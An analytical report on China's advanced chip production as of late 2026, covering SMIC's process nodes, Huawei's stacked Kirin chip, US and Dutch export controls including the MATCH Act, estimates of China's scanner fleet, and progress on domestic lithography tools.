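Reports that SMIC already makes 5nm-class chips mostly come from relabelling its N+3 process as 5nm. Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025) is typical. It cites TechInsights as confirmation, though TechInsights had described N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology.

In June 2025 an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen told Lapedus that SMIC had a "5.5nm" node on a pilot line with yields below 20%. This rumoured node may have been N+3, which reached phones about five months later. If so, either yields improved quickly or SMIC began shipping chips while yields were still poor.

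Huawei's newest phones are better evidence. Its last two process upgrades appeared first in a flagship phone chip, so a 5nm-class process should have appeared in the Kirin 9050 Pro of September 2026. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), Huawei instead presented that chip as a gain in density without conventional shrinking. Outside analyses of its dies suggest N+3 and N+2. The cheaper Mate 90 Pro has a Kirin 9035, but Huawei is unlikely to reserve a better process for a cheaper phone.

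SMIC may have 5nm-class test wafers. As of early December 2026, though, there is no good evidence of volume production.

### Stacking instead of shrinking

Huawei's alternative to a denser process is to stack one layer of transistors on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, argues that chips get faster when signals take less time to arrive, and that shrinking transistors is only one way to reduce that time. Splitting a circuit between two stacked layers replaces some long horizontal wires with very short vertical ones.

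The first product, the Kirin 9050 Pro, consists of two dies bonded face to face, with copper contacts 1.5 micrometres apart. Bùi reports that most of the main core's computing circuits sit on the upper die, with its fast memory directly beneath them. About 80,000 vertical channels carry power and signals up through the lower die, and the space around them takes up 8% of that die's usable area.

Huawei claims that density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per mm². Those figures can't be set beside the ones in the tables above, because Huawei uses a different formula:

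density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

Huawei's formula gives N+3 a density of 2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm), or about 154 million transistors per mm², based on the process's measured dimensions. That is more than a third higher than the teardown's figure of 113.4 million, before any stacking.

Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per mm² counts both layers of transistors but the area of only one. The chip contains two square millimetres of silicon for every square millimetre of footprint, so its density per mm² of silicon is 119 million, down from 155 million. Density fell partly because the second die uses the older N+2 process.

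The stacked Kirin 9050 Pro uses more silicon than the older Kirin 9030, so fewer chips fit on the same number of wafers. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives each of its two dies an area of 120.65 mm², or about 241 mm² per chip, compared with 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. About 525 stacked chips fit on one N+3 wafer and one N+2 wafer together, compared with nearly 900 Kirin 9030s on two N+3 wafers.

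Yield could widen the difference. At 0.2 defects per cm², about 79% of dies this size would work. The two dies are exactly the same size, so Huawei could bond whole wafers before cutting them, but then it couldn't reject bad dies first, and only about 62% of the pairs would be good. He Tingbo gives a yield of nearly 100% with spare connections, but this seems to describe the bonding rather than the finished chip. An outside analyst quoted by IT之家 suspects that overall yield is still low, because Huawei puts the chip only in its most expensive models. Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, calls the chip mass-produced and lists the Mate 90 Pro Max at 9,499 yuan, while the basic Mate 90, at 5,999 yuan, still uses the Kirin 9030.

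The performance gains look real. He Tingbo reports a 13% higher clock speed on the same process, and the brokerage Bernstein estimates that Huawei's gap to Apple in phone chips narrowed from about four years to three. By Huawei's measurements, the chip's graphics processor uses 58% less power for the same work. Some of that saving probably comes from doubling the number of graphics units rather than from the folding, because more units can do the same work at a lower speed and voltage.

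In the TechInsights commentary *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, Hutcheson (2026) calls LogicFolding a new name for advanced packaging and says that cost and heat have held back similar ideas for five decades. The inner layers of a stack are hard to cool. Huawei responded in a September paper, listed on ChinaXiv's *“韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破* (2026), that moving data uses most of a chip's energy, so shorter wires reduce the heat at its source. That may resolve the heat problem for a phone chip that draws a few watts, but AI chips draw far more, and measurements on a Kirin can't show that a stacked Ascend would stay cool.

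Huawei's (2026) transistor density target for 2031 also relies on stacking. Ahmad and Wagner think that going from 215 million transistors per mm² in 2030 to 295 million in 2031 would require a third layer of transistors, some use of EUV, or a much denser DUV process. Forecasters therefore can't infer from the target which process SMIC will have by then.

Huawei's AI chips will get LogicFolding later than its phone chips. On He Tingbo's roadmap, the first Ascend chip to use it is the 990, around 2030, and until then the line relies on smaller dies and more conventional packaging. Each folded Ascend would use at least two layers of logic silicon, so if Huawei succeeds, it will need more wafers from SMIC for every square millimetre of finished chip.

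## How far imported machines can carry the expansion

China depends on foreign machines to make advanced wafers. Most Chinese production lines use lithography machines from ASML or Japan's Nikon, according to a supply-chain executive in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Chinese factories are starting to receive domestic immersion machines, but HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift In The Chip War* puts planned output at only about 5 in 2026 and 20 in 2027. For the next few years, expansion will therefore depend on the machines China has already imported and those it can still buy abroad.

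### What China may buy

Export controls that stop only certain Chinese companies from buying a type of machine have proved much easier to get around than those that keep it out of the whole country. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party for the US Congress, examined both kinds of control in October 2025, using sales data from the five largest toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Together they have an estimated 80% to 85% of the market.

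EUV has been off limits the longest. The US pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine in 2019, and none has reached China since.

In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. But the department's default was to refuse licences only for equipment "uniquely required" at 10nm and below. Few machines are unique to one node, so this default covered little equipment. By the end of 2024, one toolmaker had applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. The department approved 110 and denied 22, with the rest pending or returned. The committee thinks the approvals very likely did not cover advanced equipment, though its data did not identify the items.

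In October 2022, the US went further and placed China-wide controls on tools used only for advanced chips, which for logic means 16/14nm and below. The list now has more than three dozen tools. Americans also need a licence to support factories that make such chips, even if they only service machines already installed.

Japan and the Netherlands later issued similar country-wide controls but did not adopt all the American restrictions on named companies. ASML and Tokyo Electron could therefore keep selling many tools to Chinese firms that American competitors could supply only under licence.

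The Dutch government announced its own restrictions in June 2023, and TrendForce reports that Chinese companies found licences hard to get from January 2024. They bought heavily before then, and in November 2023 the value of lithography equipment imported from the Netherlands rose by 1,050%.

For ASML's machines, the position before any new law is:

| Machine | What Chinese companies can buy |
|---|---|
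| EUV | None |
| Immersion DUV: NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | Restricted for all of China since late 2023 |
| Immersion DUV: NXT:1980i | Allowed, except that certain advanced factories need a US licence |

The last row matters most, because the NXT:1980i can make 7nm-class chips. The committee found that Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. The buyers of the 1980i were purportedly factories making older chips.

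### The MATCH Act

A bill before Congress would close much of this gap. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, the original version would have banned selling immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and servicing the machines they already had.

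By July, lawmakers were trying to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing condemned (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures (relayed in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Five days later the House and Senate released separate drafts of the defence bill with identical export-control language.

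The new text differs from the April version. Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, reports that:

- allies get 150 days to match US controls, after which the US applies its own rules to their companies' tools;
- servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories requires a licence;
- factories in China with non-Chinese owners are exempt;
- the rules expire after five years.

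Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) adds that the bill's text names ASML's immersion machines and describes the new controls as country-wide. That would be an important change, because if the ban covered only five companies, another could buy the machines instead. According to the article, the exemption covers only foreign-owned plants that exist when the law takes effect.

In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), former White House official Chris McGuire called the text softer than the original but said it would still stop exports of several critical tools that China can buy now. The change on servicing may be part of the softening. A licence requirement could amount to a ban or have very little effect, depending on how many applications the Commerce Department approves. It approved most of those for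 SMIC.

As of 9 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. The House could vote within days, but the Senate must also pass it and the president must sign it. The measure is more likely than not to survive because its language is identical in the two drafts.

The Dutch government was still lobbying against the US bill. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said it could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The investment research firm Morningstar estimated the sales at risk at €5 billion to €7 billion, or 15% to 21% of ASML's 2025 revenue, but expected ASML to redirect most of the demand elsewhere.

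Even if Congress passes the act, two of its time limits would reduce its effect on a forecast for 2035. The 150 days would give Chinese companies time to stockpile. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines worldwide in 2025. At that pace it could ship about 54 in 150 days, and China would be competing with every other customer for them. Under the five-year limit, the controls would lapse around the start of 2032 unless Congress renewed them.

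Controls could still tighten if the bill fails. The committee argues that existing US powers cover foreign-made tools because the tools contain chips produced with American technology. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, likewise thinks that Washington could restrict servicing under current rules. The Commerce Department needed no new law to send the letters that stopped some shipments to Hua Hong in April.

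### How many machines China has

The AI Futures Project says that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. It doesn't specify which kinds, but the figure can't include every kind. Customs data reported by DIGITIMES show 347 lithography machines arriving from the Netherlands in three years (93 in 2021, 78 in 2022 and 176 in 2023).

The 180 probably counts only immersion machines. The House committee gives China's share of ASML's unit sales:

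| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

If ASML had sold 131 immersion machines in each of those years, as it did in 2025, China would have bought 34, 59 and 92 of them, or 185 in total. The assumption probably overstates sales in the earlier years, and the total leaves out 2021, but it is close enough to 180 that the 180 most likely refers to immersion machines.

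Later purchases are harder to estimate. China accounted for 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024, and ASML expected a bit over 25% in 2025. If China's share of immersion machines fell in proportion, it bought around 60 in 2025. Adding a similar number for 2026 and a few dozen from before 2021 gives a total of roughly 250 to 350 immersion machines installed in China. This total includes machines in memory plants, in factories making older logic chips, and in foreign-owned plants such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

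Two larger figures are also quoted. ASML's head in China told TMTPost (2023) that the company had almost 1,400 machines installed in the country, but that total includes measuring equipment and lithography machines of every age. The claim that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025 was a mistranslation. The figure was ASML's target for yearly production capacity worldwide, according to a correction in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023).

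### Neighbouring factories and new buyers

A restriction on one factory works only if machines and wafers stay at the sites listed in the paperwork. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel et al.) describes two SMIC fabs joined by an enclosed bridge with an automated overhead track. One is on the Entity List and makes advanced chips. The other can import tools freely because it officially runs only older processes. SMIC could send a wafer across the bridge for an exposure and bring it back without moving any machines.

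Huawei's network has a similar layout. Pengjin, which was not on the Entity List in 2024, was building a cleanroom across the street from PengXinWei, which was on the list. Pensun, another company not on the list, had a new fab beside SMIC's in Shenzhen.

These cases show that an opportunity existed, but not that anyone took it. Satellite images can show a bridge but not which wafers cross it. Pengjin may in fact be making power chips, as other reports say.

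Common ownership gives more reason for suspicion. According to the House committee, one investment company belonging to the city of Shenzhen owns PengXinWei, the memory maker SwaySure, the chip firm Pengxinxu and the toolmaker SiCarrier. PengXinWei went on the Entity List in December 2022, but SwaySure and Pengxinxu stayed off it until December 2024. Between those dates, both became top-30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers.

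Lam Research's sales suggest that buying can shift quickly from one group of Chinese companies to another. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to Chinese companies that the US had already restricted fell by about $900 million, while sales to companies restricted only later rose by about $2 billion. The committee says that Lam "may have" redirected its sales, but does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. Much of this equipment was for memory, so the sales figures can't be used to estimate 7nm wafer production.

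Toolmakers could also avoid the rules by shipping from their foreign plants. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Lam could not ship an etching chamber to China from the US, but could legally sell the same chamber from its Malaysian factory if no Americans took part. The US has since extended its controls to tools made in Malaysia, South Korea and Israel, but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

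### How many scanners 100,000 wafers need

A lithography machine, or scanner, handles a wafer once for each exposure. The number of scanners a fab needs is therefore:

scanners = wafers per month × immersion exposures per wafer ÷ (wafers per hour × uptime × hours per month)

With 10,000 wafers a month, 40 exposures, 150 wafers an hour, 85% uptime and a 30-day month:

10,000 × 40 ÷ (150 × 0.85 × 720) ≈ 4.4 scanners

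SMIC publishes none of these inputs, so all of them are assumptions. Forty exposures is plausible for a 7nm-class process, because the finest wiring layer alone may take five, but the true number could be much higher or lower. The table therefore gives a wide range.

| | Favourable | Central | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per wafer | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Wafers per hour | 200 | 150 | 100 |
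| Uptime | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Scanners for 45,000 wpm | 10 | 20 | 54 |
| Scanners for 100,000 wpm | 23 | 44 | 119 |
| Scanners for 600,000 wpm | 139 | 261 | 714 |

Today's output of roughly 45,000 wpm needs only 20 scanners under the central assumptions and 54 under the unfavourable ones. China imported several times that many in 2021–2024. It also has enough immersion machines for 100,000 wpm even in the unfavourable case, but that would use a third to a half of the whole fleet. China already needs those machines to make memory and 28nm chips, some of which are in short supply.

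SMIC could more than double its 7nm output with machines already in China, provided that it can get hold of them. If it can, it could expand for the next few years without better Chinese immersion machines. The AI Futures Project claims that further advanced expansion will require significant progress in those machines, because export controls have cut SMIC off from new foreign ones. However, ASML has not cut off all restricted companies. The committee counts $2.98 billion of ASML's 2024 sales as going to Chinese firms that were under US restriction at the time, though some of these were memory makers.

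The leaked goal of adding 500,000 wafers a month by 2030 would be harder to meet. It would bring the total to 600,000, which would take nearly every immersion machine in the country in the central case and more than twice as many as the country has in the unfavourable case.

A 5nm-class process would also need more scanners. At 60 exposures per wafer, with the other central assumptions unchanged, producing 100,000 wafers a month would take 65 machines rather than 44. Those machines might also have to be more accurate, and China hasn't been able to order the newer models since the Dutch rules took effect. It still has the ones it bought earlier, but their number can only fall.

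### What would run out first

For now, Chinese fabs are more likely to be short of the tools used alongside scanners than of scanners themselves. Zhao Haijun's remark that SMIC had bought key equipment but might lack the supporting tools is consistent with this, as are the toolmakers' sales. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American firms' sales to restricted Chinese companies fell by 56%, to $786 million, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. The American firms specialise in depositing and etching films and inspecting the results, the steps that multi-patterning repeats most often. An advanced Chinese fab may therefore have found it easier to get another scanner than another American inspection machine.

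Some of these tools have substitutes. Tokyo Electron sells etching and deposition equipment, and Chinese suppliers are improving quickly in both. But a fab still needs tools from every category.

If the MATCH Act passes and the Commerce Department refuses service licences, maintenance could become the tightest limit on the expansion. Scanners need spare parts and regular servicing by specialists. ASML was expanding its Beijing repair centre in 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that if the US stopped all sales and service involving any American content, existing Chinese fabs would be badly handicapped, "if not inoperable", within six months.

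Six months is probably too pessimistic for SMIC's 7nm lines. American engineers have needed a licence to service them since 2022, yet output has grown. This is only a partial test, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could continue their servicing. SMIC has also had years of warning and could have stockpiled parts. If its advanced lines use 20 to 54 of about 300 scanners, the state could keep them running for some time by stripping parts from other factories' machines. The Huawei-linked EUV prototype already contains parts salvaged from old ASML equipment.

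A gradual loss is more likely, with uptime falling, overlay drifting, and the fab scrapping more wafers. If uptime fell from 85% to 60%, producing 100,000 wafers per month would take 62 scanners instead of 44, and China has that many. Worse overlay is harder to fix by adding machines, and it would hurt N+3 more than N+2, and a 5nm-class process most of all.

### Did the controls work?

China had no 7nm-class production when the Netherlands blocked EUV exports in 2019. It now has 7nm-class capacity of about 45,000 wafers a month, and critics can reasonably call that a failure of the controls. China also spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, although the rules became much stricter in between. Each restriction changed which tools Chinese firms bought, or which firms bought them, more than how much they bought.

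Defenders can point out that China got little for its money. The House committee describes the growth of advanced logic capacity since 2020 as "limited", and China still accounts for only about 4% of the world's sub-10nm wafers, compared with roughly a quarter of foundry capacity at all nodes. Patel and colleagues judge that SMIC's advanced fabs would not be viable without subsidies, and SMIC's wafers reportedly cost customers much more than TSMC's.

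The committee's assessment may have been too low from the start, or may now be out of date. It cites a US government estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. On the central estimates, China's advanced capacity also grew by half during 2026, after the committee reported.

Much of the dispute over export controls comes from comparing China's output with different things. Critics of the controls compare it with zero, while defenders compare it with what China would have made if it could have bought any machine it wanted. Nobody can observe that second amount, and for wafers it might not even be higher than actual output. Some of the growth in Chinese output is a result of the controls, because without US controls on chips Huawei would probably still be a large customer of TSMC, and SMIC would have had less reason to build 7nm lines.

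The evidence that restrictions have slowed China is clearest for EUV. TSMC took two years to get from 7nm to 5nm with EUV, while SMIC has spent more than four without reaching 5nm. SMIC might have been slower anyway, but its lag has grown at the point where EUV begins to matter. The company-by-company restrictions have a much weaker record. They cut American firms' sales to listed buyers, but sales to unlisted buyers and by foreign suppliers offset at least part of that drop.

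Better evidence would come from inside the factories. If SMIC's scanners sit idle because it lacks an inspection tool, the controls are limiting its output. If every machine is running and the wafers are bad, the problem is more likely to be process skill or the lack of EUV. A record of where each NXT:1980i ended up would show how many went from "older-chip" factories to 7nm lines. Data on SMIC's capacity by node would also help, because the controls should slow its 7nm lines much more than its 28nm ones.

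The MATCH Act would also test whether imports are the main limit on China's growth in advanced chipmaking. If China loses new immersion machines and servicing in 2027, a sharp slowdown would suggest that they are, while adding capacity for 15,000 to 20,000 advanced wafers a month each year through 2029 would mean that they are not. The first year's growth would be weak evidence, since Chinese fabs would still be installing machines bought in the 150 days before the rules took effect.

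## Replacing imported tools with Chinese ones

Chinese fabs that lost access to foreign machines could expand only as fast as Chinese toolmakers could supply replacements. Replacing foreign machines is becoming realistic for older chips, because Chinese suppliers sell working machines for most steps of the process. Few of those machines have been proven at 7nm, and no Chinese lithography scanner is known to have been.

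### What the localisation rate measures

The official localisation rate, the Chinese share of the equipment that Chinese fabs buy, was 35% in 2025, above that year's target of 30% and up from 25% in 2024. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) traces the 35% figure to the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

Outside estimates are lower. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a study for the brokerage Bernstein, puts the rate at 21%. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2%, up from 8% in 2021. The lowest figure, 13.6%, comes from research relayed by CFi.CN in *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026).

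| 2025 | Industry association | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| All equipment | 35% | 21% |
| Etching | Over 40% | 31% (dry etching) |
| Thin-film deposition | Over 40% | 27% |
| Metrology and inspection | 25% | 10% |
| Lithography | 18% | Low single digits |

Company sales favour the estimates in the middle. CFi.CN values the Chinese equipment market at $49.3 billion in 2025 and gives Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, revenue of $5.1 billion. AMEC, which specialises in etching, probably took about $1.4 billion, if its second half matched its first, and the cleaning specialist ACM Research took $0.9 billion. Those three firms alone add up to 15% of the market, so 13.6% looks too low. But for the rate to reach 35%, smaller firms would have had to sell another $10 billion of equipment. (The check is rough, because some of this revenue comes from exports and from other industries.)

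The official 18% for lithography is even harder to believe as a share of spending. ASML's sales to China in 2025 were between €8 billion and €11 billion, so a Chinese share of 18% would mean about €2 billion of Chinese lithography machines. No Chinese company is known to sell anything close to that amount. The association may be counting machines rather than their value, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* notes that most of the 18% is tools for older chips and for packaging.

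Even an accurate rate would be a poor guide to 7nm lines, because it mixes purchases for those lines with much larger purchases for older logic and memory. The Chinese production lines on which TrendForce lists Chinese machines all make older logic or memory chips. Naura supplies more than 60% of the furnaces on SMIC's 28nm lines, Piotech supplies 30% of one type of deposition machine at the memory maker YMTC, and ACM Research sells cleaning machines to Hua Hong for 28nm.

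The average localisation rate can also be high even when Chinese suppliers can't provide an essential tool. If lithography makes up a quarter of a line's cost, a fab could buy everything else from Chinese suppliers, report a localisation rate of 75%, and still be unable to make any wafers without ASML's machines.

Advanced fabs may have bought more American equipment in 2025. Lin and colleagues found that Lam Research's revenue in China rose by 36%, while Applied Materials' fell by 12% and Tokyo Electron's by 20%. They think this was mainly because most of the new demand came from advanced logic, where Lam is strong. They also note that most dry-etching tools are not banned.

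### The 50% rule

Beijing now requires chipmakers to source at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The rule is unpublished, but Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a Reuters report, describes it, citing three people. Companies that want state approval to build or expand a plant must prove through their procurement tenders that they meet the threshold. Officials usually reject applications that fall short and eventually want plants to use only Chinese equipment. YMTC's third fab in Wuhan has already passed 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

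Officials relax the rule for advanced lines, because Chinese suppliers can't yet provide every tool. It therefore has the least direct force at 7nm.

Its indirect effect could be larger. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) identifies the lack of close feedback from fabs as the critical barrier to qualifying Chinese tools at advanced nodes. Toolmakers improve their machines by seeing how they fail on real wafers, but a former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and gave Chinese firms little chance. A rule that puts more Naura machines on SMIC's 28nm lines gives Naura that experience, and some of it should carry over to 7nm.

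Yole Group projects a localisation rate of only 39% in 2030. The rate would be close to 50% or higher if every new line met the threshold, so Yole evidently expects many exceptions.

### Etching, deposition and the other steps

Among Chinese chipmaking tools, etching tools are the closest to use in 7nm production. By December 2025 Naura was testing them on one of SMIC's 7nm lines, soon after deploying similar tools at 14nm, two people told Reuters. Naura ranked fifth in the world by equipment sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, according to TrendForce.

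AMEC sells about as much dry-etching equipment as Naura. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports that AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026. TrendForce reports that one of AMEC's etching tools for 5nm has entered validation at TSMC. This is better evidence of quality than a sale in China, because TSMC can buy whatever machine it likes, but TSMC hasn't yet approved the tool for production.

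TrendForce reports that AMEC's chairman, Gerald Yin, wants the company to supply more than 60% of high-performance equipment types within five to ten years. Even if AMEC succeeds, its customers would still need other suppliers for up to 40% of those types in the early to mid-2030s.

Huawei-backed SiCarrier has the broadest ambitions. At a trade fair in March 2025, it showed about 30 tools for etching, deposition, metrology and testing. Tom's Hardware reports that SiCarrier had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) of orders by September 2025. Little is public about how well the tools work.

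Chinese suppliers of deposition tools do best with the less demanding methods. In 2024 they had about 10% of the world market for physical vapour deposition and 7% for chemical vapour deposition, but less than 1% for atomic layer deposition, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Atomic layer deposition builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, and fabs commonly use it for the thin, even film that becomes the spacers in multi-patterning. A high localisation rate for deposition may therefore not include the atomic layer deposition machines that SMIC needs most for its finest layers.

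CSET cautions that market share lags behind innovation and does not measure what a company can do. Its data also omit tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself, so they could exclude machines made within Huawei's network.

| Equipment | Main Chinese suppliers | Where they stand |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Naura, AMEC | Naura in tests on SMIC's 7nm line, December 2025 |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | Established at older nodes, weak in atomic layer deposition |
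| Cleaning and resist removal | Naura, ACM Research | About half of Chinese demand |
| Polishing | Hwatsing | Almost 11% of the world market in 2023 |
| Doping | Naura and others | 13% of Chinese purchases |
| Metrology and inspection | SiCarrier and others | 10% to 25% of Chinese purchases |
| Resist coating and developing | Kingsemi | 28nm, aiming for 14nm |
| Immersion lithography | Aishengna | First machines, not yet qualified |

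### The immersion scanner

For most of its history, China's effort to build a scanner centred on the state-backed company Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). SMEE's most advanced product on sale is the SSA600, a dry scanner for 90nm chips, which it first built as a prototype in 2011. Its immersion machine, the SSA/800, was meant for 28nm, but no fab is known to have used it. In late 2023 a shareholder claimed that SMEE had developed a 28nm machine, but later retracted the claim.

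A contract from December 2025 is a better guide to what SMEE can reliably deliver. Tom's Hardware reports that a government buyer ordered an SMEE scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm for about $16 million. An overlay error of 15 nm is nearly half the distance between the finest wires in SMIC's N+3 process.

The newer effort began at Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2022 and affiliated with SiCarrier. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner. Early results were promising, according to TrendForce's summary of the report, *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025). The scanner was designed for 28nm, but Yuliangsheng aimed to reach 7nm with multi-patterning.

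The Tom's Hardware article *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool* likens the scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008, a model for 32nm-class chips. According to the article, such a machine probably couldn't make 7nm chips without a major redesign, and ASML developed the much later NXT:2000i for that purpose. A tool as advanced as the 2000i may not be necessary, since the NXT:1980i can also make 7nm-class chips. But the 1980i improves on the 1950i, and a 7nm process leaves much less room for error than a 28nm one. By one published comparison of SMIC's process, the layers up to the second level of wiring take about 19 multi-patterning masks, all of which have to line up.

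On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Reuters soon identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one source, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

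Aishengna was founded in August 2023. It has two state-owned shareholders, 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital, and no website. The source said the company had absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and company records show that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. The source also said that the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's.

Five machines is a small number to call "mass production". ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026). If ASML's shipments grew in line with its capacity, to about 169, Aishengna's 20 machines in 2027 would be about 12% of that number.

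Nobody has published the Chinese scanner's throughput, overlay or wafer yield. Throughput alone could change these machines' output severalfold. Under the central assumptions used earlier for imported scanners, 25 machines could support about 57,000 wafers a month at 7nm, but only about 13,500 at 50 wafers an hour and 60% uptime.

Most of the scanner's components are Chinese, but Tom's Hardware reports that some critical ones come from Japan and that delays at Chinese suppliers held back output in 2026. The reports don't identify the Japanese parts, but the laser and the optics are plausible candidates because Chinese suppliers are weak in both. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) describes Beijing RSLaser's most advanced laser as a prototype for 65nm and 90nm machines, well short of what a 28nm immersion scanner needs. Japan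 could stop supplying the parts, and making four times as many machines in 2027 would further strain Chinese suppliers that were already late.

It is unclear whether any of the five machines has reached a customer. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered all five. A day earlier, Reuters had described the deliveries as still to come. CFi.CN still called them "expected" on 5 November, but it may only have been repeating the July reports. As of early December 2026, there is no good public evidence of production-line results.

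Past claims about Chinese lithography give reason for suspicion. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that local governments, universities and companies exaggerate their progress because good news brings recognition and money from Beijing. One of its examples is a machine from Hangzhou that uses an electron beam to write lines 8 nm wide, but draws them point by point, which is far too slow for volume production. The Aishengna reports are more credible than most such announcements because they came from unnamed people speaking to foreign journalists, and the company has announced nothing. But they seem to rely on only a few sources, and readers can't tell how much those sources knew about the machine's performance.

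Aishengna's scanner could raise China's 7nm output even if it never prints the finest layers of 7nm chips. If SMIC used it for 28nm chips, or for the coarser layers of advanced ones, it could move ASML machines to the finest layers. China would then produce more 7nm-class wafers but would still depend on imported scanners.

### From a delivered machine to volume production

New DUV machines typically need at least a year of adjustment before they are stable enough for production, according to the Financial Times report. Five machines shared among three companies would give each only one or two to learn from, which would make it hard to tell a design flaw from a fault in one machine.

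In the first stage, installation, engineers assemble the scanner in the cleanroom and connect it to its laser and to the track, the machine that coats wafers with resist and develops it after exposure. They then use test wafers to check that the scanner meets its specifications. Signs of failure at this stage would be late deliveries or a buyer that takes one machine and postpones the next.

Public tenders are little help in tracking how far Chinese tools have replaced imported ones. Reuters counted 421 orders by state-affiliated bodies for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. The average order was about 2 million yuan ($290,000), far too little to buy a scanner.

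Next, the fab has to match the new scanner to those it already has. Every lens distorts the image slightly, and a wafer may pass through several scanners. If a Chinese scanner prints one layer and an ASML scanner the next, any difference between their distortions becomes an overlay error. A fab that couldn't match them would have to keep the Chinese machine on a separate line or use it only for layers with loose tolerances. Outsiders would then see Chinese scanners going only to older lines while SMIC kept looking for second-hand ASML machines.

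Process tuning takes longer. Engineers adjust the focus, exposure, resist and subsequent etching until features come out the right size across the whole wafer. They may also have to redraw masks whose shapes compensate for imperfections in another maker's lens. Problems are hard to detect because a machine can stay "in validation" for years without anyone admitting that it has failed. A missed deadline is probably the best sign of trouble. SMIC reportedly aimed to start bringing Chinese scanners into production lines in 2027.

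Qualification is the final step before volume production. The fab runs the machine for months on real products, compares the yield with that of its existing lines, and tests whether the finished chips last. Analysts at JP Morgan, quoted in The Straits Times, stress that volume production depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. A scanner that failed qualification would get no repeat orders, or only orders for 28nm lines.

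Even passing customer qualification doesn't guarantee high sales volume. A resist from the Chinese company Nata passed in December 2020, but Nata earned only a little over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) from this type of resist in 2024, according to China Services Info's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self sufficiency*.

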